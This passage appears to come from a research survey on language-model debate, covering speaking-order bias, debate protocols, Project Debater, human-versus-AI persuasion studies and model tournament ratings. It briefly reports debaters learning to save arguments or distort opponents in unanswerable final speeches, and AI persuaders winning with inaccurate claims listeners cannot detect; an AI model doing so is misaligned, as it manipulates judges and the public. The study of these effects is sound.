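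In a three-round debate with simultaneous turns, each debater can answer two of the other's three speeches. With sequential turns, B speaks second and can answer all three of A's speeches, while A can still answer only two of B's. B gets one more reply than A however many rounds there are. Because A can't reply to B's final speech, any distortion in it goes uncorrected, and B can save a strong argument for that speech. Models can learn to do this in training, as a later section explains. The judge also reads B's final speech just before deciding.

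The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the second speaker in sequential debates won significantly more than half of the 290 debates in five of the six model pairs. The exception was o3, the strongest debater, against Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the weakest, where the difference in ability may have outweighed the effect of speaking order. A single judge model decided all these debates, and its decisions might have been more consistent if the questions had had agreed answers.

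Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between simultaneous and sequential turns, and took this as a sign that the asymmetry is unimportant. But they measured how often the judge chose the correct answer, not how often the second speaker won. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time with simultaneous turns. With sequential turns, the judge might be right 85% of the time when the second speaker has the correct answer and 65% of the time when the first speaker does. If the two cases are equally common, average accuracy is still 75%, but the second speaker wins 60% of debates. Their result is therefore compatible with an advantage for the second speaker. Even if average accuracy stays the same, that advantage matters to someone who needs the right answer to one particular question.

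**Simultaneous turns.** Carro and colleagues chose this remedy in 2026, citing their own earlier result. It gives both debaters the same information and the same number of replies. But both final speeches go unanswered, so each debater has a reason to save an argument for the end, and the judge still has to read one of the speeches last. Every reply also arrives a round late, and the debaters can spend a round without addressing each other's arguments.

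Seeing the current round might help debaters engage with one another's views, but the evidence is weak. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, had groups of three models discuss the effect of world events on inflation. Models that saw the current round explicitly took up one another's views in about 4 more turns per 100 than models that saw only the previous round, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The models were also working together rather than competing.

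British Parliamentary and policy debate both have a rule against new arguments in closing speeches, which reduces the value of holding an argument back. A program cannot easily tell a new argument from a new reply to an old one, so the judge has to enforce the rule, and a debater can present a saved argument as a reply. The rule also doesn't stop the last speaker from misrepresenting what the other side said, which can do as much damage as a new argument.

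With one model per side, policy debate's practice of reversing the speaking order before the rebuttals would give the order A, B, A, B and then B, A, B, A. B would have the advantage of two consecutive speeches in the middle, and A would have the advantage of speaking last.

The two advantages need not be equal. In the American school version, the first affirmative rebuttal has 5 minutes to answer 13 minutes of opposing speeches. For models, two consecutive speeches may be little different from one speech with a larger word limit. Policy debaters accept that the affirmative side speaks last partly because it has the burden of proving that its plan is worth adopting. When two models argue for rival answers to a factual question, neither has that burden, so this reason for giving one side the last word does not apply.

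Researchers can combine any of these with a second run that reverses the speaking order. This averages out the advantage from speaking order over the two debates, although each verdict may still be biased. If the verdict changes with the order, researchers at least know not to trust it.

### Protocols in use

TreeDebater and the debates run by Belluzzo and colleagues are both based on the Oxford format. *An AI vs AI debate tool to surface strong arguments and test*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an amateur's site that also uses the format. The site assigns two models to sides at random and has readers vote before and after the debate. Its developer hopes to rank models by how often they change minds. The table compares the first two protocols with three that researchers designed to study how debate affects a judge.

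| Protocol | Turns and limits | Debaters and sides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Three rounds, usually simultaneous | Two models with opposite answers | A judge model picks an answer |
| *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, 2025 | Three stages, with 4-minute openings and 2-minute closings | One side for the motion and one against, then exchanged | The audience, by swing |
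| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | Three turns each, about 200 words, simultaneous or sequential | Pairs drawn from four models; in sequential debates one debater chooses its side | A weaker model picks a side |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Three simultaneous turns each, 100 words | Two copies of one model, with a true and a false statement | People or weaker models, alone or in panels, choose a statement and give their confidence before and after |
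| Belluzzo and colleagues, 2026 | Six turns | A model against an experienced human debater | Five raters name a winner, score 11 qualities and give their position before and after |

All five protocols consist of separate turns, so they lack the free discussion that fills nearly half of a broadcast debate. In this research, "Oxford-style" means little more than a motion, two sides and a check on whether anyone changed their mind. Comparing a model's win rates across protocols is also risky, because a model that is good at compressing an argument into 100 words may not be good at sustaining one for 4 minutes.

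### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether model X or model Y argues better, and chooses the motion "Schools should ban smartphones during the school day". The researcher must define the ban, or the two sides may argue about different ones. In this example, pupils hand in their phones on arrival and collect them when they leave, with exceptions for medical needs.

Each debater's prompt gives the motion, the definition and its side, followed by these rules:

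- Persuade a reader who will vote on the motion before and after the debate.
- Keep to your side throughout. You may admit that an opponent is right about a particular point.
- Take any facts and figures from the attached collection of sources, and quote them word for word.
- Stay within the word limit for each stage.

The program checks every quotation against the sources, much as a tool in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues checked quotations from an article. It sends back any speech that is too long. The debate then has five stages, all with simultaneous turns.

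| Stage | Limit per side | What both sides see | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening | 300 words | The motion, definition and sources | Make your case |
| 2. Questions | Two questions of 40 words | Both openings | Ask about the weakest parts of the other side's case |
| 3. Answers | 100 words per answer | The openings and all four questions | Answer directly before adding any qualification |
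| 4. Rebuttal | 250 words | Everything from stages 1 to 3 | Quote each claim before answering it; this is the last chance to add an argument |
| 5. Closing | 120 words | Everything from stages 1 to 4 | Explain why your side has the better case, without new arguments or evidence |

The opposition might open by arguing that children who travel alone need a phone for safety. The proposition can then ask which journey a pupil would have to make without one, given that pupils get their phones back when they leave. The opposition has to admit that there is none, and may argue instead that parents need to reach their children during the day. The opposition might then ask what a teacher should do about a pupil who claims to have left their phone at home. In its rebuttal, it can quote the proposition's answer and argue that checking would use up teaching time.

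If the proposition first brings up bullying in its closing speech, the judge should ignore that argument. A closing claim that schools already spend as much time enforcing their present rules is harder to judge, because it answers the opposition's point about teaching time but is also a new fact that the opposition cannot challenge. The prompt should settle such cases in advance, for example by excluding any factual claim that first appears in a closing.

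The judges can be paid raters or models. Before the debate they see only the motion and its definition, and vote For, Against or Undecided with a confidence from 0 to 100. Afterwards they read the transcript, with the debaters labelled only by side, and follow these instructions:

- Judge the arguments in the transcript, and do not reward length or polish.
- Do not treat an argument as proven merely because nobody answered it.
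- Ignore arguments and factual claims that first appear in a closing speech.
- Vote on the motion again and give your confidence.
- Say separately which side argued better, and why.

X and Y then switch sides and debate the motion again. Judges receive each of the two transcripts in both reading orders, which makes four versions. Each human rater should read only one version, because the arguments in it could influence their first vote on another.

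Suppose that with X as the proposition, the proposition gains 12 points and the opposition 6. With Y as the proposition, the gains are 10 and 8. The proposition therefore wins by 6 points and then by 2. If *s* is the advantage of arguing for the motion and *m* is X's advantage over Y, then:

***s* + *m* = 6 and *s* − *m* = 2, so *s* = 4 and *m* = 2**

Most of X's 6-point win came from having the easier side. The value of *s* also includes much of the advantage that starting opinions give to one side, as long as both groups of raters start with similar views. The calculation assumes that X's advantage is the same on either side, which may not be true if one of the models is strongly biased for or against phones. Because the motion has no agreed answer, a win for X does not show that schools should do what X recommended.

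### What a live debate has that a transcript does not

A live speaker can see that the audience is bored and change course mid-sentence, or laugh off an awkward question. DeepDebater restores some of the performance by turning its debates into audio and video with talking heads, but this does not let its debaters respond to an audience. For research, the loss of live performance is partly a benefit, since charm and jokes can win votes without improving the argument. Belluzzo and colleagues went further and anonymised their debates.

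Losing the follow-up question is harder to defend. A moderator who hears an evasive answer can ask again at once. In the worked example, the opponent can only point out the evasion in its rebuttal, when the other side has already moved on to its own rebuttal. More rounds of questions would help but would also give the judge more to read.

Human debaters also have reputations. An expert who invents a figure in front of an audience may have to answer for it for years, whereas a model starts each debate with no record unless someone keeps one. At the Oxford Union, members can speak from the floor and raise points both sides have missed. A judge who reads only a transcript depends on what the two debaters wrote, and when both are copies of the same model, as in the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, they are likely to miss the same things.

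## Language models against experienced human debaters

The first machine to debate human champions in public was an IBM system that was not a language model. IBM began building it in 2012, and it debated before live audiences in 2018 and 2019. Researchers have since compared language models with experienced debaters. In written debates, a model from 2024 won about half the time. Newer models clearly did better than the debaters at persuading people in private conversations.

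### Project Debater

In *An autonomous debating system*, Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) describe IBM's Project Debater and the simplified version of student parliamentary debate they designed for it. Both sides learn the motion 15 minutes before the debate starts. They then take turns giving three speeches each, of up to 4, 4 and 2 minutes, and the audience votes before and after the debate. The format has no questions, so Project Debater never had to answer a follow-up.

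Project Debater was a chain of components. One searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, and neural networks ranked the results and classified which side each sentence supported. Another stored arguments that people had written or edited for whole classes of motion, such as that bans can create black markets. To prepare rebuttals, the system listed claims the opponent might make, turned the opponent's speech into text and checked which of those claims appeared in it. Apart from stock replies to words like "harmful", it could answer only objections it had predicted. A rule-based program then grouped the material by theme and fitted it into a template.

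IBM's Project Debater held its first public debates in San Francisco in June 2018. It argued for subsidizing space exploration against Noa Ovadia, Israel's 2016 national debate champion, according to IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate*. It also debated Dan Zafrir, and The Irish Times scored the event as one win each for the machine and the humans.

In the best-known contest, on 11 February 2019, Project Debater faced Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world championships. MPR News (2019) broadcast it as an Intelligence Squared debate, with John Donvan moderating. Project Debater argued that governments should subsidize preschool because it helps the poorest. Natarajan replied that subsidies do not address the causes of poverty and mostly benefit middle-class families. About 800 people attended, and 416 people voted both before and after the debate, according to Government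 Technology.

| Position on preschool subsidies | Before | After | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| For (Project Debater) | 79% | 62% | −17 |
| Against (Natarajan) | 13% | 30% | +17 |
| Neither | 8% | 8% | 0 |

The figures for the supporters come from The Jakarta Post (2019), and Synced (2019) reported the opposition's rise from 13% to 30%. VentureBeat (2019) described the contest as an apparent draw in changing minds, with 17% moving each way, but it appears to have counted a single 17-point shift from Project Debater to Natarajan twice.

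Natarajan clearly won under the rules, but he had the advantage of starting far behind. Slonim and colleagues point out that Project Debater could gain at most 21% of the audience, while Natarajan could gain 87%. If each debater had converted 26% of the other's supporters, the swing would have been the same as the actual one. Although the audience moved towards Natarajan, almost 60% said in a separate poll that Project Debater had enriched their knowledge of the subject, and only 20% said so of Natarajan.

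One debate is weak evidence of a system's general ability, so the Nature paper also tested Project Debater on 78 motions. Crowd workers rated opening speeches from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. Project Debater scored well above every other automatic system tested, including a version of the early language model GPT-2, but significantly below expert human debaters.

Slonim and colleagues then had raters read a longer exchange: an opening speech by Project Debater, an opposing speech by a human expert and a second speech by Project Debater. On 50 of the 78 motions, raters' average agreement that the first speaker was giving a "decent performance" was at least 4 out of 5. This test was undemanding because raters did not compare the machine with its opponent. The expert had also recorded the opposing speech in reply to another human, so nobody in the test tried to rebut Project Debater.

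Some of the IBM system's mistakes came from misinterpreting the motion. It brought up livestock in a debate on whether to increase the use of artificial insemination. In a debate on whether to stop subsidizing athletes, it listed sports injuries and illnesses and only partly addressed the subsidy. The researchers concluded that debate was a field where "humans still prevail", and they presumed that a single end-to-end system could not readily take it on. But a general-purpose language model can now produce every speech in a debate from a prompt, without any of IBM's special components.

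### A model in 100 Oxford-style debates

In the most direct test of this ability against people, Belluzzo and colleagues entered Llama 3.1 Instruct 405B, a large language model from Meta, in 100 six-turn Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced debaters.

The model's win rate was 51.2%. This presumably means it won 256 of 500 verdicts, with five raters judging each of the 100 debates, since one winner per debate would give a whole-number percentage. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 47% to 56%. But raters who read the same debate will often agree. If they always agreed, there would in effect be only 100 results, and the interval would widen to roughly 41% to 61%. The model was therefore competitive with these debaters, but the result does not establish whether it was slightly better or slightly worse.

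It did better in the ranking by average performance score, where it came 6th out of 21. That sounds more impressive than winning half the time, and the scores on individual qualities offer a likely explanation:

- **Presentation.** The model generally scored higher than the humans on qualities such as clarity, confidence and formality.
- **Substance.** The model and the humans scored about the same on most of these qualities, including convincingness, evidence and originality. The evidence score reflects how good the evidence seemed to raters, not how accurate it was.

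If the performance score gives weight to presentation, a polished debater can rank highly without winning more debates. The human averages are also less reliable than the model's, because each is based on about five debates, while the model's is based on all 100. A few lucky or unlucky debates could move a person several places in the table.

Raters' own positions on the motion also tended to shift towards the side they named as the winner, whether that was the model or the human. Raters gave both their verdict and their new position after the debate, so it is unclear whether one influenced the other. Good arguments may have changed their minds, leading them to give the win to whoever made those arguments. Or they may have chosen the clearer and more confident speaker as the winner, then moved towards that speaker's position to be consistent. Something else, such as sympathy with one side's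 values, could also have affected both answers.

To help settle this, one group of raters could only name winners, while another only gave its position before and after reading. If the second group still moved towards the sides the first group chose, a wish to agree with one's own verdict could not be the reason. Until someone runs such a test, the shift in position is not independent evidence that the winners deserved to win.

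The model is also old. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, almost two years before the paper appeared, and much more capable models are now available. A win rate near 50% reasonably describes how Llama 3.1 compared with these 20 people, but a current model would probably win more often.

### Champion debaters in one-to-one conversations

Two of the researchers behind those debates, Kobi Hackenburg and Hannah Rose Kirk, also worked on a much larger project with newer models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, whose plans were published before data collection, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

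In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for the statement, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. To isolate the effect of persuasion, the researchers subtracted the change in ratings among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

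The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered them bonuses for persuading people.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
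| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 16 hours of research and 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

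The debaters did best of the four human groups, but the AI models still shifted people's views about 50% more. Even the best individual humans do not seem to have been able to match the models. The highest individual estimate, for one of the coached debaters, was 9.9 points, which is 4 points below the AI average in the first two experiments.

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

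The debaters trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 afterwards. (The 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average across three experiments.) But their own persuasiveness improved by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, so nearly half of the narrowing seems to come from the AI performing slightly worse. Coaching may have helped the debaters a little, but it did not teach them to do what the AI was doing.

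#### What happened when the AI had to slow down

The debaters took about 95 seconds per reply and wrote about 54 words, while the AI answered almost instantly and averaged 294 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write messages of human length.

To match the debaters' average length, the researchers adjusted the word limit every day. If *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of conversations already collected, the next day's target was:

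**target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)**

For example, if the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 57 at the halfway point, its new target would be 45, which would bring its final average down to 51. Individual messages could still be longer or shorter.

Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The researchers changed speed and length together, so the result does not show which mattered more, but some combination of the two clearly accounts for most of the AI's advantage.

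Hackenburg and colleagues think the underlying cause is the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were.

The volume of information probably explains much of the AI's lead, but the coached debaters complicate this explanation. With coaching, they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of four or five. They were just as persuasive as the restricted AI with fewer than half as many claims, perhaps because they chose their points well or responded more closely to the other person. A comparison of group averages also cannot show that adding a claim to a conversation makes it more persuasive.

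Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who argues that persuasion by facts is good news for human reasonableness because what anyone can be persuaded of will depend on what can reasonably be claimed about reality. But listeners in these conversations mostly could not tell good evidence from bad, so his argument offers little reassurance.

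Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation therefore left little lasting change, but the AI still led by 1.5 points, so its advantage was not just a momentary reaction to the amount of text it wrote.

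The fourth experiment, which included no debaters, tested behaviour instead of opinion. After talking to an AI or a professional canvasser, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person over the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

### Why the two results are hard to compare

The 51.2% win rate and the 4.6-point lead measure different things. The win rate comes from Oxford-style debates in which the model and a human argued against each other and a third person decided who had done better. The lead comes from conversations in which the AI and the humans argued separately for the same policies, to different people. A persuader could move someone's opinion by several points and still lose a debate on the same policy to an opponent with a good answer.

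Having no opponent matters especially for an AI that relies on making many claims. The person it is talking to can question them, but usually knows less about the subject and has not prepared. An opposing champion debater could use the weakest of the 37 claims to cast doubt on the rest. But a debater with a strict word limit could not answer them all, and some judges might count the unanswered ones as conceded. Neither study tests which effect is stronger.

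Conversation also lets a persuader respond to one person's doubts. In a debate, the speaker has to guess what the raters or the audience find unconvincing and also spend time answering the opponent. Skill in one setting may not carry over to the other, either for language models or for the elite debaters, who had trained to persuade judges in spoken contests rather than strangers in a text chat.

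Typing put the human debaters at a further disadvantage. The platform blocked copying and pasting, so they could not use prepared passages, and they could not type while waiting for a reply. Speaking at 150 words a minute, a person can say nearly 240 words in 95 seconds, almost as many as in the AI's average message. The debaters spent some of those 95 seconds reading and thinking, but a spoken debate with equal time limits, like the one between Project Debater and Natarajan, would still remove much of the AI's advantage in word count.

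The restricted AI tied with the coached debaters, so it is plausible that equal limits would also produce a close contest in a debate. But the experiments used different models. The conversations involved systems released up to 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which may argue better than Llama 3.1 at any length. Repeating the 100 debates with a current model and the same word limit for both sides would help separate the two explanations. If the new model won far more than half, Llama's age would account for much of the gap between the studies. If it won only about half, the more likely explanation would be that an opponent and equal limits cancel most of AI's advantage in conversation.

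## Debates between language models as a test

Contests with human debaters are slow and expensive, so few models take part. When models both debate and judge, researchers can run hundreds of debates for a few dollars and rank dozens of models.

### How debates become a ranking

A tournament needs a list of motions and a schedule of opponents. In a full round-robin, every model meets every other model twice on every motion, and they swap sides the second time. One or more judge models then read each transcript and pick a winner. A panel is safer than a single judge because judge models have different biases.

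The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Thirty-five models make 595 pairs, so a full round-robin with two debates per pair on each of 50 motions would take 59,500 debates. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a schedule with fewer matches, the Swiss system used in chess, in which players keep meeting opponents of similar skill. Six rounds between 35 models would take about 100 matches instead of 595. Each match in the study had four configurations, and a player's score was the sum of the win probabilities the judge model gave it, so a slight preference counted for less than a firm one.

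When models face different opponents, a simple count of wins is misleading. Twelve wins in 20 debates against weak opponents may be a worse record than nine in 20 against strong ones. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a single rating and assumes that the difference between two ratings determines the chance of winning. If A's rating is *a* and B's is *b*, then:

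**P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*) / 400))**

A program searches for the ratings that make the actual results most probable. A tie usually counts as half a win for each side. The number 400 comes from the Elo system in chess and sets the scale, so a model 400 points ahead should win ten debates for every one it loses.

Two published debate ratings, 1767.8 and 1703.9, differ by 63.9 points. Dividing that by 400 gives about 0.160, and 10^(−0.160) is about 0.692, so the higher-rated model should win 1 / 1.692 of the time, or 59%.

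That result assumes the 400-point scale, which is very common, though a leaderboard could use another. *The Token Games* (2026) uses it for duels in which models set each other puzzles, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses it for about 1.8 million comparisons of chatbots. Leaderboards differ more in where they put the zero. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* sets an early version of GPT-4 at 1000, while *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) adds 1500 to every score. A rating of 1767.8 can therefore be interpreted only by its difference from other ratings in the same table.

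The formula also predicts the results of debates that never took place. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, A should beat B 64% of the time and C 76% of the time. This works only if debating skill lies on a single scale. If A usually beat B, B usually beat C and C usually beat A, no set of ratings could fit those results. Such loops seem to be rare. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) compared 11 models in all 55 possible pairs and found only one marginal exception to a consistent order.

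Cao and Zhao rejected Bradley-Terry in favour of TrueSkill, which also tracks the uncertainty of each rating. When they added a new model to the tournament, DeepSeek V3's Bradley-Terry rating rose from 1963 to 1981, which they consider drastic, while its TrueSkill score fell only from 492.0 to 489.4. But the two systems use different scales, so the sizes of these changes can't be compared. On the 400-point scale, an 18-point gain turns an even match into one that the stronger side wins about 53% of the time. If the other models' ratings rose by the same amount, DeepSeek V3's expected win rates against them did not change.

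### Tournaments on open motions

Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, ran an early tournament of this kind. Nine models debated 25 open-ended topics, such as whether alternative energy can effectively replace fossil fuels. Each pair debated each topic twice, switching sides, and a model won the topic only if the judge, GPT-4, ruled for it in both debates. Many topics therefore had no winner. Llama 2 70B beat the much smaller Llama 2 7B on nine topics, drew 16 and lost none. GPT-4 beat Llama 2 7B on 24.

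The final ranking closely matched the one on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. The two rankings disagreed about three of the 36 pairs of models, which gives a distance of 0.083. This is encouraging, but matching the Chatbot Arena ranking was not very demanding, because the models differed so much in size and age that many other tests would probably have ranked them similarly.

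GPT-4 was both the judge and the winner. Moniri and colleagues argue that the judge cannot bias the game because the game is symmetrical. Having each model play both roles does cancel out a preference for one side or for the last speaker, but a judge that prefers GPT-4's way of writing would still favor GPT-4 in either role.

Two smaller experiments partly address this worry. Three student volunteers each judged 50 debates between two Llama 2 models and agreed with GPT-4's verdicts 81% of the time. Moniri and colleagues also had Llama 3 70B judge all eight of Llama 2 13B's matches. GPT-4 still beat Llama 2 13B, by 21 topics to none, so that victory did not depend on GPT-4 judging itself. But Llama 2 13B, which had lost to Mixtral by five topics to none with GPT-4 as judge, beat it by eight to four with Llama 3 70B as judge.

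The LLM Debate Benchmark, a leaderboard published on GitHub, is much larger, with 3,138 completed debates between 35 models, or about 179 per model. It has six current judge models. If each debate gave a simple win or loss, the rating of a model in the middle of the table would have a margin of error of about 50 points from chance alone. The margin on the difference between two such models would be about 70 points, so a lead of 64 points, as in the example above, would be suggestive but not conclusive. Collecting several verdicts per debate should narrow these margins, but probably not by much, because the judges all read the same speeches.

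The choice of judge can change ratings by a similar amount. *JudgeArena* (2026) replaced human voters with a judge model in 2,000 comparisons between 20 chatbots. The resulting ratings differed from the human ones by an average of 54 points per chatbot.

Pairs of judges in the LLM Debate Benchmark agreed on the winner 58% of the time overall, and 85% of the time when both picked a clear winner. Most of their disagreement seems to be about whether a debate had a clear winner. If "no clear winner" counts as a verdict, these percentages imply that only one of the two judges saw a clear winner in at least 32% of comparisons, and that they picked opposite winners in at most 10%. A panel like this can separate a strong debater from a weak one, but the ranking of closely matched models will depend partly on which judges are used.

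### Exam questions turned into debates

Cao and Zhao designed their tournament to solve a problem with exams. If a model has seen a test's questions during training, a high score may only show that it remembers the answers. They therefore took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and turned each into a debate:

1. They remove the wrong options and keep the question and the official answer.
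2. One model receives the official answer and defends it.
3. The other model's prompt says that this answer is wrong, so it has to propose an alternative and argue for that.
4. A judge, GPT-4o, sees the question and the transcript but not the answer key. It names a winner or asks for another round.
5. If there is still no winner after five rounds, the defender wins.

Each pair of models debated every question twice, once in each role, for a total of 5,500 debates. DeepSeek V3 came first with 759 wins out of 1,000, just ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the best exam score. The debate and exam rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

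Cao and Zhao attribute some of the differences to skill in debate. For example, they say Claude 3.5 Haiku placed sixth in the exam but fourth in the debates because of superior argumentation. But an exam score based on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a shift of one or two places could easily be noise.

To test whether debates resist memorisation, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the exam questions themselves and entered it again.

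| Llama 3.1 8B | Before training on the test | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | 50% | 82% |
| Debates won against the original model | 50% in theory | 46% |
| Debates won against DeepSeek V3 | 17% | 16% |
| – when defending the official answer | 22% | 26% |
| – when attacking it | 12% | 6% |

Cao and Zhao conclude that the trained model debated worse, but they ran too few debates to establish that. With 50 questions and two roles, each overall win rate comes from 100 debates. A model as good as the original would often win 46 or fewer, and against DeepSeek V3 the trained model won just one fewer debate than the original. The experiment does show that a 32-point gain on the exam brought no visible improvement in debate.

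Even that is less surprising given the rules. The defender is given the official answer and the attacker has to argue against it, so neither has much use for a memorised answer. However, Cao and Zhao plan to publish their transcripts, so later models may train on the arguments that beat the reference models and memorise those instead.

One head-to-head result matters more for using debate to find the truth. When Mistral 7B, the weakest debater, defended the official answer against DeepSeek V3, it won only 10% of the time. Unless the answer key has many errors, the judge sided with a false answer in about 45 of those 50 debates. Cao and Zhao rightly cite this as evidence that their method separates strong models from weak ones. But they also argue that persuasive rhetoric doesn't work on hard questions unless the debater has the correct answer, and this result suggests that it still works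 very well against a weak enough opponent.

They also repeated a smaller tournament between four debaters with seven different judges. Six judges put the debaters in the same order. The seventh, Mistral 7B, kept failing to give its verdict in the required format. The program awarded those debates to the defender by default, so all four debaters won about half the time under that judge.

All six judges ranked the four debaters in the same order, but the gaps between the debaters' win rates varied by judge. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the best debater won 78% of its debates and the worst won 20%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 56% and 42%. Ratings based on these results would therefore be much further apart with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

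### How models rate their own chances

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) studied whether debaters can tell how well they are doing. Ten models debated six policy motions in three rounds, with both sides giving their speeches simultaneously. After each speech, each debater rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The experiment had four set-ups of 60 debates each and cost $13 in model fees.

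| Debaters | Mean confidence after the opening | Mean confidence after the closing | Debates with both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model; the prompt says they are equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies of one model; the prompt also gives their chance as exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies of one model; each side sees the other's estimate | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

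The debaters were already confident before they read their opponents' speeches, and they became more confident as the debate went on. Stating the odds in the prompt lowered their average opening confidence to exactly 50%, though Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36% and GPT-4o mini 57%. Confidence still rose during the debate, but nearly all of the increase came just after the debaters read each other's opening speeches, and the small rise after that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

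#### Is 50% the right baseline?

Prasad and Nguyen treat any confidence of winning above 50% as overconfidence. This can be unfair to an individual debater. Their panel of judge models gave the opposition about 70% of the debates, so a debater who knew this should have started with a confidence of about 70% when opposing the motion and 30% when proposing it. A strong model should also expect to beat a weak one, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average opening confidence of 67% against other models may have been about right.

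However, accurate estimates of the chance of winning must average 50% across all debaters, no matter how unequal the sides or the models are, because every debate has one winner and one loser. The final average of 83.3% was therefore 33 points too high. When models debate copies of themselves, each model's own estimates must also average 50%, because it always takes both sides.

This argument does not depend on the judges, which matters because different judge models gave different verdicts on the same debate, and a judge could change its verdict when it read a debate again. Prasad and Nguyen say they cannot determine who really won any particular debate.

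"When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win" goes too far in calling it a logical impossibility for both sides to put their chances above 75%. Each debater has just written a closing speech that the other has not read, so each may have reasons for optimism that the other lacks. But the estimates were still badly wrong as a group. Both sides were above 75% in 37 of the 60 debates between different models, and only half of those 74 debaters can have won.

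The wording of the prompt is a more serious concern. The models were asked for a "bet" and told to think of it in dollars, but a sensible bet need not equal the probability of winning. Someone with a 60% chance of winning at even odds might reasonably stake everything they had. The betting language could therefore have raised the figures, but the third set-up suggests that it was not the main cause, since debaters told that their chance was 50% mostly gave numbers near 50.

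#### People and newer models

Human debaters also overestimate their chances of winning. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study by Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep in which US college debaters put their chances at 65% on average. This is close to the models' opening estimate when facing their own copies, and 8 percentage points below their estimate when facing different opponents.

People's estimates varied much more, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the models in mixed debates. Prasad and Nguyen take this as a sign that people adjust their estimates to the situation. That is plausible, but the variation could also come from differences in temperament. It would show good judgement only if the more confident debaters won more often.

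Changing the prompt reduced the problem. When debaters were instructed to consider explicitly why their opponent might win, their confidence rose by only 3 percentage points during the debate, from 67% to 70%. When they were falsely told that their opponent was highly skilled, it rose by 6.7 points.

The ten models in the experiment, which included o3-mini and GPT-4o mini, are now far behind the best ones, and nobody appears to have repeated it with current models. Two later studies measured something related, a model's confidence that its answer to a question is correct, and found it similarly stubborn. *CRAwDAD* (2025) had two models debate questions about cause and effect. A model that kept its answer after criticism was no less confident than before, and a model that changed its mind often became more confident in its opponent's answer than it had been in its own.

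*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports that confidence in the second round of a debate correlated closely with confidence in the first (0.69) but hardly at all with whether the answer was right (0.10). Answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct about 58% of the time, slightly less often than answers given with 60% to 70% confidence.

If current models behave the same way, a debater's estimate of its own chances of winning can't replace a judge's verdict. Rules that allow a debater to concede may not help much, since a model that rates its chances highly is unlikely to concede.

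### New arguments and values in the transcripts

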